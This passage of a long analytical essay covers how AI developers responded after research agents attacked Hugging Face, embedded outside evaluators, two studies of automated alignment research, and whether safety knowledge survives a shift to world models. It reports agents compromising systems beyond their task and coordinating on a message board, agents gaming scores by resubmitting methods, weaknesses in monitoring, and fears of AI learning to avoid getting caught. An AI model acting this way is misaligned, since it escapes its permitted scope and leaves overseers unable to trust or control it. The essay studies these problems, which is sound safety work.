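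OpenAI is also changing who talks to whom during an incident by adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing incident plan, with named teams and clear authority to stop a run. This addresses the communication gap between the people who saw the message board and the people who rebuilt the package service. Of all the changes, it comes closest to what GCA needed. No results are available yet, and a procedure written after one incident may not suit the next one as well.

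OpenAI also removed the package service from the research system and now requires risky workloads to run behind two independent layers of network controls. It has begun using its own models to search for weaknesses. It also plans to check alignment throughout development, including in models it will never release. This gives the safety team a reason to examine a model like the one behind the attack, which a check tied to release could have missed.

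Some existing safeguards might have helped if OpenAI had used them in the test. In early experiments, agents running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. But a test with all the product safeguards would no longer measure the models' full ability. Better engineering can only partly resolve this conflict between the safety team's aims of testing safely and measuring full ability.

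OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It did not automatically allow lower-risk cybersecurity tests to restart. A halted test can't cause another incident, but the developer loses the information the test was supplying. A long halt would leave the safety team with an increasingly outdated picture of what its models can do.

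### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have also begun to let outside evaluators in for longer periods. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with about as much access as an employee. They can watch a model during training, talk to staff and look for blind spots. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

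Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had started to receive this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six people have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. The lack of access to architecture could be a significant gap, because architecture can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in text.

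OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, another research group that evaluates AI models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's plan to examine models in training, in tests and in internal use. A test before release would miss the internal use. Apollo Research may also publish the limits on its access, which would let readers judge how much its findings cover.

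Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. Transluce can see only the models and documents that OpenAI has approved in advance, and METR's assessment will be narrower than it proposed. OpenAI has reasons to be careful, since evaluators could take valuable secrets to its competitors.

Henderson and Clark's theory suggests that a company may pass its information filters on to outsiders if it selects the staff and documents they see. This would make the outsiders less useful, since they help partly by not sharing those filters. In June, for example, evaluators who spoke only to people chosen by OpenAI's leaders might not have heard about the message board. Free access to staff would have improved their chances, though they would still have needed to ask the right people.

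The results so far come from short visits. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, but nobody has reported how many weaknesses OpenAI's own staff would have found with the same time and instructions. The longer assessments at OpenAI have just begun. They will be more informative if the evaluators record when they first noticed each problem and whether anyone inside the company already knew.

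## Automated alignment research: a change in how the work is done

The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave safety teams something new to study, and similar agents now do part of the teams' own research. These agents propose a way to train a model, write the code, run the experiment and report the result. An experienced team may lose some of its advantage because a newcomer can rent the same agents.

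Two studies from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results. In one, agents found better ways to correct a model's bad behaviour than experienced researchers had proposed. In the other, agents wrote two research papers that experts rejected.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures of language models to correct. Four concern honesty: stating something the model knows is false, making claims that a source doesn't support, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy), and answering confidently without knowing. Three concern security and privacy: complying with a disguised harmful request, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and revealing personal information. The other three are power seeking,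 reward hacking and social bias.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents shared their results on a leaderboard. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and an automated monitor checked their code for both.

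For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the results from the three to five benchmarks for each failure. A geometric mean multiplies the figures together, so a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

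The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one benchmark to optimize for, their gains did not generalize, so the broader gains depended heavily on people having chosen several different benchmarks.

For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

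Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have done well by luck. The geometric mean probably widened the difference, because a first attempt that fails on one benchmark scores zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The researchers would presumably have fixed some of these if they could have tried again.

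Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from one human idea each, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. A written suggestion from an experienced researcher therefore added little, perhaps because the agents had already read the relevant research. In a single test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey cut the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%. The agents seem to have depended on published research, which newcomers can use as easily as incumbents can.

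The study's blog version had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning ones that somebody already knows how to measure.

### The same model on questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions with no benchmark to aim at. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about controlling the "personas" a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model was built for. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model fees for each question, plus GPUs, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original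 authors then graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. People intervened mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. Africa also thought the main personality traits looked hand-picked and one measure was possibly circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen of the University of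 Toronto called this "a huge leap" and found little in the paper that earlier work hadn't done.

Both agents had begun with reasonable hypotheses, which resembled the authors' own early ideas, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent.

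Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Chen and colleagues may also be biased, since two of the three worked at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme and they were testing Anthropic's model.

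The two studies are compatible. Agents with a score could quickly learn whether an idea worked and discard it if it failed, while agents without one had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues also set a higher standard, because a conference paper has to contribute something new, whereas 98% of the methods for sycophancy in the study by Chen and colleagues built on one published approach.

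### How much research AI leads at the developers

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the underlying scale, which the research organization Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

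In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities.

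Both companies were measuring themselves. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine which tasks had succeeded. Agent-workdays measure running time, which may not produce anything useful. Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) criticized one that Anthropic used in a risk report, partly for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

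METR has since made its own estimate with access to Anthropic's staff and data. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

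None of these figures measures how much *safety* research AI leads, but the use of computing power gives a hint. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one week of July, safety took about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and 12% of the computing power for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic's safety work therefore seems to have relied more heavily on AI-run research than its other work did.

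### Four skills, with different prospects

A safety researcher writes code, designs experiments, chooses problems and judges results.

Agents are taking over much of the coding. At OpenAI, attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them. Anthropic reports that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output will have grown by less. Using this figure, Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that output has still more than doubled, assuming the code is as good as before, although some colleagues at METR disagree.

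If a trustworthy score exists, agents can replace some skill in designing experiments by trying many designs and keeping the best. Without such a score, experimental design was among their main weaknesses. An experienced researcher's ability to recognize an unsuitable dataset would have helped both papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned.

Neither study tested whether agents can choose problems. People picked the ten failures and their benchmarks, and wrote the two research questions. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's "research taste", its judgement of which problems are worth solving. The evidence suggests that agents have done little to replace human skill at choosing problems. That skill has probably become more valuable, since a team can now pursue a well-chosen problem faster. Chen and colleagues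 point out that agents have nothing to optimize if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Cooperation among hundreds of agents was probably such a failure before July.

Skill at judging results gains value most clearly, because agents produce more than people can check. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. Anthropic later estimated that in some teams, reading everything from employees' sessions with Claude could take more than half the working week. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

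Some of the checking is easy. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) also worry about honest mistakes. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so a result could look convincing but contain an error that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then be confident in a model it had failed to align.

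AI reviewers can help, but in the study by Kirgis and colleagues they listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Someone still had to recognize which fault ruined the paper.

### What newcomers and incumbents gain

A newcomer can now buy engineering skill cheaply. Each agent in the study by Chen and colleagues cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost a little under $1,000, plus the cost of GPUs. The human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues also published their code and benchmarks. Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the code for an earlier system, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Its agents outperformed people on one alignment problem, training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

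In the original break-even example, a task required 100 units of knowledge and the incumbent already had 60. Suppose that 40 of the 100 units are engineering and 60 are judgement, and that the incumbent has 30 of each. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones. If agents supply all the engineering, the incumbent's engineering experience no longer gives it a lead, but it has only 30 units of judgement left to learn, while the newcomer has 60.

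An incumbent inside an AI developer may also get capable agents earlier. The last row of the table covers the case where the newcomer waits three months for a good enough model and can do nothing useful until then.

| | Incumbent needs | Newcomer needs | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 8 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| Both have agents from the start | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
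| Newcomer gets agents 3 months later | 6 months | 15 months | 9 months |

An incumbent that takes seven months to recognize a change would finish five months before the newcomer if neither had agents. If both had agents, the incumbent would finish a month after the newcomer, but the newcomer's three-month wait would put the incumbent two months ahead again. A newcomer that spent the wait learning judgement, however, would lose nothing by waiting. The calculation also favors newcomers by assuming agents do all the engineering, when OpenAI's researchers still intervene in many tasks.

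Unequal access is already affecting research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of its public version, Fable 5, to do frontier AI research. Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that no outsider could have run without Anthropic's cooperation. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8, before it had received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

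Stronger agents, like extra computing power, do little for a team that still trusts an outdated benchmark.

### Whether people will still learn to judge

Researchers have usually learned to judge experiments partly by running them. Someone who has spent a week tracing a surprising result to a mistake in the data will probably suspect the data next time. If agents run the experiments and find the mistakes, newer researchers may get less of this practice.

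Changes at Anthropic give some reason for concern. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) describes an internal study that the company published in October. The study found that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. The company says that independence and the ability to make decisions now matter more in hiring. However, it was also growing fast and restructuring, so the study can't show that AI caused the fall. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of employees' sessions with it in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

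These figures cover who gets hired and what they do, so they don't measure whether anyone's judgement has got worse. A closer parallel comes from a law firm that Anthropic interviewed for another study. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that when AI began writing first drafts of some documents there, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together. This is one firm's account, and legal drafting differs from research, but a safety team could do something similar.

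If people do learn judgement more slowly, incumbents benefit relative to newcomers for a while. Suppose both teams have agents from the start but learn 3 units of judgement a month instead of 5. The incumbent then needs 10 months and the newcomer 20, so the break-even delay rises from 6 months to 10. The incumbent keeps its lead only while its experienced people stay, and it will have trouble replacing them if it has hired few juniors.

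Agents could also help junior researchers learn faster by letting them see the outcomes of far more experiments. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. A trainee could read such a paper, predict how well the method would work and then check the score. Kirgis and colleagues have released their experts' reviews, so a trainee could also compare their own criticisms of an agent's paper with those of someone who spent months on the question. Trainees could easily repeat the prediction exercise hundreds of times, but only for failures that already have a benchmark. Comparing reviews would teach them more about problems without a benchmark, but each new example takes up an expert's time.

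## A move away from language models: what would carry over

Agents, shorter reasoning and automated research change how language models work or how people use them, but do not replace them. Some researchers expect the most capable AI to come from a different design. That shift could make more of safety teams' technical experience obsolete than any other.

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. He left Meta in late 2025 to build an alternative to language models at a new company, AMI Labs. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

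Predicting the next word works very well for language. But AMI Labs describes data from cameras and other sensors as continuous, noisy and largely unpredictable, so a system that tries to predict all of it does badly. LeCun therefore thinks a model trained on text misses most of what can be learned about the physical world. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

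LeCun wants to build "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes the type he favours, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, keeping only what helps to predict the future, and then predicts the next list. For a video of a ball rolling past a tree, the numbers should describe the ball and not the leaves. The system can then choose the action with the best predicted result.

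The research is at an early stage. A JEPA can make its predictions trivially correct by representing every observation with almost the same numbers, so that it learns nothing. Preventing this "collapse" is still a central problem. LeCun himself says that human-level systems won't arrive next year.

He also argues that language models are unreliable because they write one token at a time. According to Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble*, the models' errors accumulate exponentially. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining an answer, a 1,000-token answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer would almost never be right. But the errors aren't independent if a model can notice and correct its mistakes, and agents now repair their own code over days. The argument about sensor data is stronger, though it applies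 more to robots than to software research, where most of the data is already text.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align brain-like AI, notes in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that people can do things no AI can yet do alone, such as founding a company and building it into a large business. He argues that the brain must use a fairly simple learning method, because its design fits in the genome. Language models instead get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which quickly brings them up to what people already know but offers no clear way past it. Byrnes expects someone to find the brain's method, probably in 5 to 25 years, and use it to build a far more capable system.

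Byrnes also expects the change to be sudden. With no text to imitate, the new system would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself. It would look useless for most of its development, then pass human level soon after reaching it. He guesses that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, done within about two years. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He also guesses that training a human-level system would need roughly one consumer graphics card.

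If Byrnes is right, established safety teams would lose complementary assets as well as skills. One such asset is their access to unreleased models, which is valuable because only a few companies can build the best ones. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train the new kind of AI.

The brain shows that such a method exists, but not that it is easy to find or can run on computer chips with little compute. Byrnes also believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this in the post. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom and doom 1* objects that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core method, so there is little reason to expect it within five or ten years. Another, on the Alignment Forum copy, points out that developers could combine the new method with imitation of text, which would make the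 system useful earlier and progress more gradual.

### Reasons to expect language models to last

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance disagree with him and see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that talk about reaching superintelligence by scaling up language models.

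Their best recent evidence is what the models have done since Byrnes wrote. In June 2025 he expected language models to remain research tools comparable to a search engine or a code editor. By September 2026, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure. Agents have also beaten experienced researchers' ideas for correcting known alignment failures, although agents did badly on open-ended questions. Both results count against his forecast. No result so far meets his stricter test of building a billion-dollar company with no human help.

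In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander makes a different objection. He argues that even if advanced AI does need a new design, it may not be far off. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In one common version, if the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

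t ÷ (t + a)

The transformer is nine years old, so a rule based only on the age of the last advance gives a 25% chance of an equally important one within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the 25% point is about five years away. These numbers are weak evidence because the rule uses no other information about AI. But Alexander is right that needing a breakthrough doesn't by itself put advanced AI far in the future.

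He also expects developers to stay with language models as long as scaling works. If scaling stalls, they would quickly try existing alternatives with the computing power they already have. The same companies would then build the new systems, and their safety teams would keep their access to unreleased models.

### A model that keeps learning

Developers could also make a large change without giving up language models by adopting continual learning, in which a deployed model's weights keep changing as it works. At present, developers normally freeze a model's weights after training. As Byrnes points out, the model can then add to its knowledge only within its context window, the text it can take in at one time.

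A model might then soon behave differently than it did in tests before release. Byrnes notes that an AI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Copies of the model could also diverge, whereas today a test of one copy is informative about all of them. Suppose one copy in 1,000 has learned something dangerous. A team that tests 100 copies at random has about a 90% chance of finding no such copy, and would need to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

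Supervision would be harder too. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines an AI that has spent six months working out the strategy for a new company. A weaker AI that checks one decision in a thousand can't judge that decision properly, because it hasn't learned what the first AI learned. But Byrnes also sees an advantage, which is that if the reward signal keeps operating, it can correct many mistakes soon after they happen. It can't correct irreversible actions, or teach the AI about things the AI deliberately avoids trying.

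For a safety team, continual learning would be close to an architectural innovation. The model, tests and monitors would all look familiar, and the old tests would still run and produce plausible scores, but those scores would be much weaker evidence of later behaviour.

### Four kinds of safety knowledge

The table shows the assumption about a model that each kind of knowledge depends on and whether that assumption would still hold. The last column covers both LeCun's and Byrnes's designs. Neither exists in an advanced form, so the entries are extrapolations.

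| Knowledge | Assumption about the model | With continual learning | With a world model or brain-like system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | It already has human-like behaviour to select from | Weaker: later learning may undo the training | Fails unless the system also imitates people |
| Interpretability tools | Its internal states match concepts people can identify | Weaker: tools may need refitting as weights change | Fails for tools that need a vocabulary; may hold for others |
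| Dangerous-capability tests | Its abilities stay much the same after the test | Fails | Fails if the system keeps learning |
| Incident and release procedures | It stays contained until a review before release | Holds at first, but one review is no longer enough | Containment is still possible; the review may come too late |

Byrnes illustrates the first assumption with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of writing it. Imitating human text raises the chance to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30%. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the chance improves. Human feedback only has to favour some existing behaviours over others, and developers often add a penalty that keeps the model's behaviour close to what it was before this feedback.

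A brain-like system would get its aims from rewards alone. Byrnes fears that if people's judgements supplied the reward, such a system would learn to avoid getting caught. LeCun is far less worried about AI, but he doesn't plan to rely on rewards from people's judgements either. In a talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he says he wants systems that are safe by design, whereas language models depend on fine-tuning.

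Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research disagrees, writing in a comment on Byrnes's second post that interpretability and training from human feedback would transfer straightforwardly. His view is partly supported by history, because the researchers who invented training from human preferences first used it on game-playing agents that had never imitated human text. A team would probably keep its skill at collecting judgements, but its evidence that the method produces good behaviour comes mostly from language models, so it would have to gather new evidence.

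Some older experience could regain value. Byrnes expects reward hacking to be a serious problem in brain-like systems, so researchers who studied it in agents trained from scratch would have a head start.

The Jacobian lens, an interpretability tool, translates a model's activations into words, but a JEPA trained on video has no vocabulary to translate them into. A probe could still work, because it needs only activations and labelled examples. But the team would have to find new examples, and it may be hard to decide what a dangerous plan looks like inside a system that controls machinery.

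Skill in designing revealing tests remained useful after the earlier shift to language models and would probably remain useful after this one, but many existing tests would not. AMI's planned applications include industrial process control, and a set of written hacking tasks would provide little evidence of whether a system could damage a chemical plant.

Knowledge of containment seems most likely to carry over. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun calls the year's incidents totally preventable and blames them on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. He also says the agents did exactly what people had asked, which is hard to reconcile with the outside investigators' finding that OpenAI's agents recognized the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task. But poor isolation clearly contributed, and its lessons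 apply to any software on a network. Byrnes, too, wants developers to work out procedures for isolated testing before the new systems look important.

He is much less hopeful about checks before release, because he thinks superintelligence may arrive while developers are still exploring what they have built. OpenAI's unreleased research model has already caused serious harm during that stage.

### How optical lithography outlived its limits

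Abandoning language-model experience early would also be risky, as the history of chipmaking shows. In 1977 experts confidently predicted the limit of optical lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light. They thought wavelengths below about 0.24 microns would be impractical and that lenses could not exceed an aperture of 0.167. With k at 1, the formula for the smallest image gives

1 × 0.24 ÷ 0.167 ≈ 1.4 microns

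The formula was sound, but Henderson shows that the figure of 0.167 depended on experts' assumptions that aligners would keep the scanner's mirrors, that glass lenses had little room to improve, and that chipmakers would always need a depth of focus three times the smallest image. All three assumptions proved wrong, and k also fell. Engineers had worked with these conditions for so long that they mistook current performance for a physical limit.

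Later forecasts failed in the same way. By 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement for optical lithography within three or four years. Semiconductor Digest describes a later industry plan to replace it at 0.10 microns, which "didn't last long". Goossens reports that k has now fallen below 0.30 for the most demanding layers made with deep-ultraviolet light.

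Leaving optical lithography early would have been expensive. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which SemiWiki calls the "big blind alley". The first X-ray machines aimed for features of 1 to 1.5 microns, but optical machines kept improving, and by 1994 X-ray machines needed to reach about 0.1 microns to replace them. A firm that gave up optics in 1977 would have lost its place in the main market for decades and stopped learning about the lenses and resists that kept optics ahead. Hogan (2002), in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?*, said the industry expected extreme-ultraviolet machines by the end of that decade, but they entered volume production only around 2019.

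Arguments about the limits of language models may contain similar assumptions. For example, LeCun's complaint that they lack lasting memory is weaker if a model can store notes outside itself, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. A safety team that dropped its language-model work because of such an argument would lose the ability to check the systems people use. Henderson adds that predicting a limit can make it come true if firms respond by investing elsewhere.

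After 1977, experts kept predicting the end of optical lithography. The technology lasted, but the lead in optical aligners passed from Perkin-Elmer to GCA and then to Nikon. Language models could likewise remain dominant for decades and still change enough to leave today's safety teams behind.

### Whether an obvious change helps an incumbent

A radical change destroys more knowledge than an architectural one but should be easier to recognize. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have nothing to read in a JEPA, so the team would know at once that it needed another method. With an architectural change such as continual learning, a team might trust its old test scores for months.

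An incumbent can be better off after a change that makes more of its knowledge useless if it recognizes the change sooner. Suppose, as before, that the task requires 100 units of knowledge and everyone learns 5 a month, so a newcomer needs 20 months. A radical change leaves the incumbent with only 20 useful units, so it needs 16 months of learning. If it recognizes the change after one month, it finishes three months ahead of the newcomer. The incumbent in the earlier example had 60 useful units but took 15 months to recognize the change, and it finished three months behind.

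But a newcomer would erase this lead if it hired people with 20 units' worth of useful knowledge, perhaps from robotics or neuroscience. It is also easier to see that a system is different than to see that it matters. On Byrnes's account, the new design would look unimpressive until two years or less before superintelligence, and perhaps until the same week. A team that waited for an impressive demonstration might then have too little time, even if it was ahead of every newcomer. To start earlier, it would have to take the risk MIRI took and choose a design to study before anyone knows which will succeed.

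The change would be harder to recognize if developers combined the two designs. Greenblatt expects language models to become components of any new system of this kind, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l'ambition d'une IA qui comprend le monde* reports that AMI now presents world models as complementary to language models. For example, a robot could use a world model to choose its actions and a language model to explain them. The explanation would look like the chains of thought that safety teams already know how to read, but the world model might have made the decision without it.
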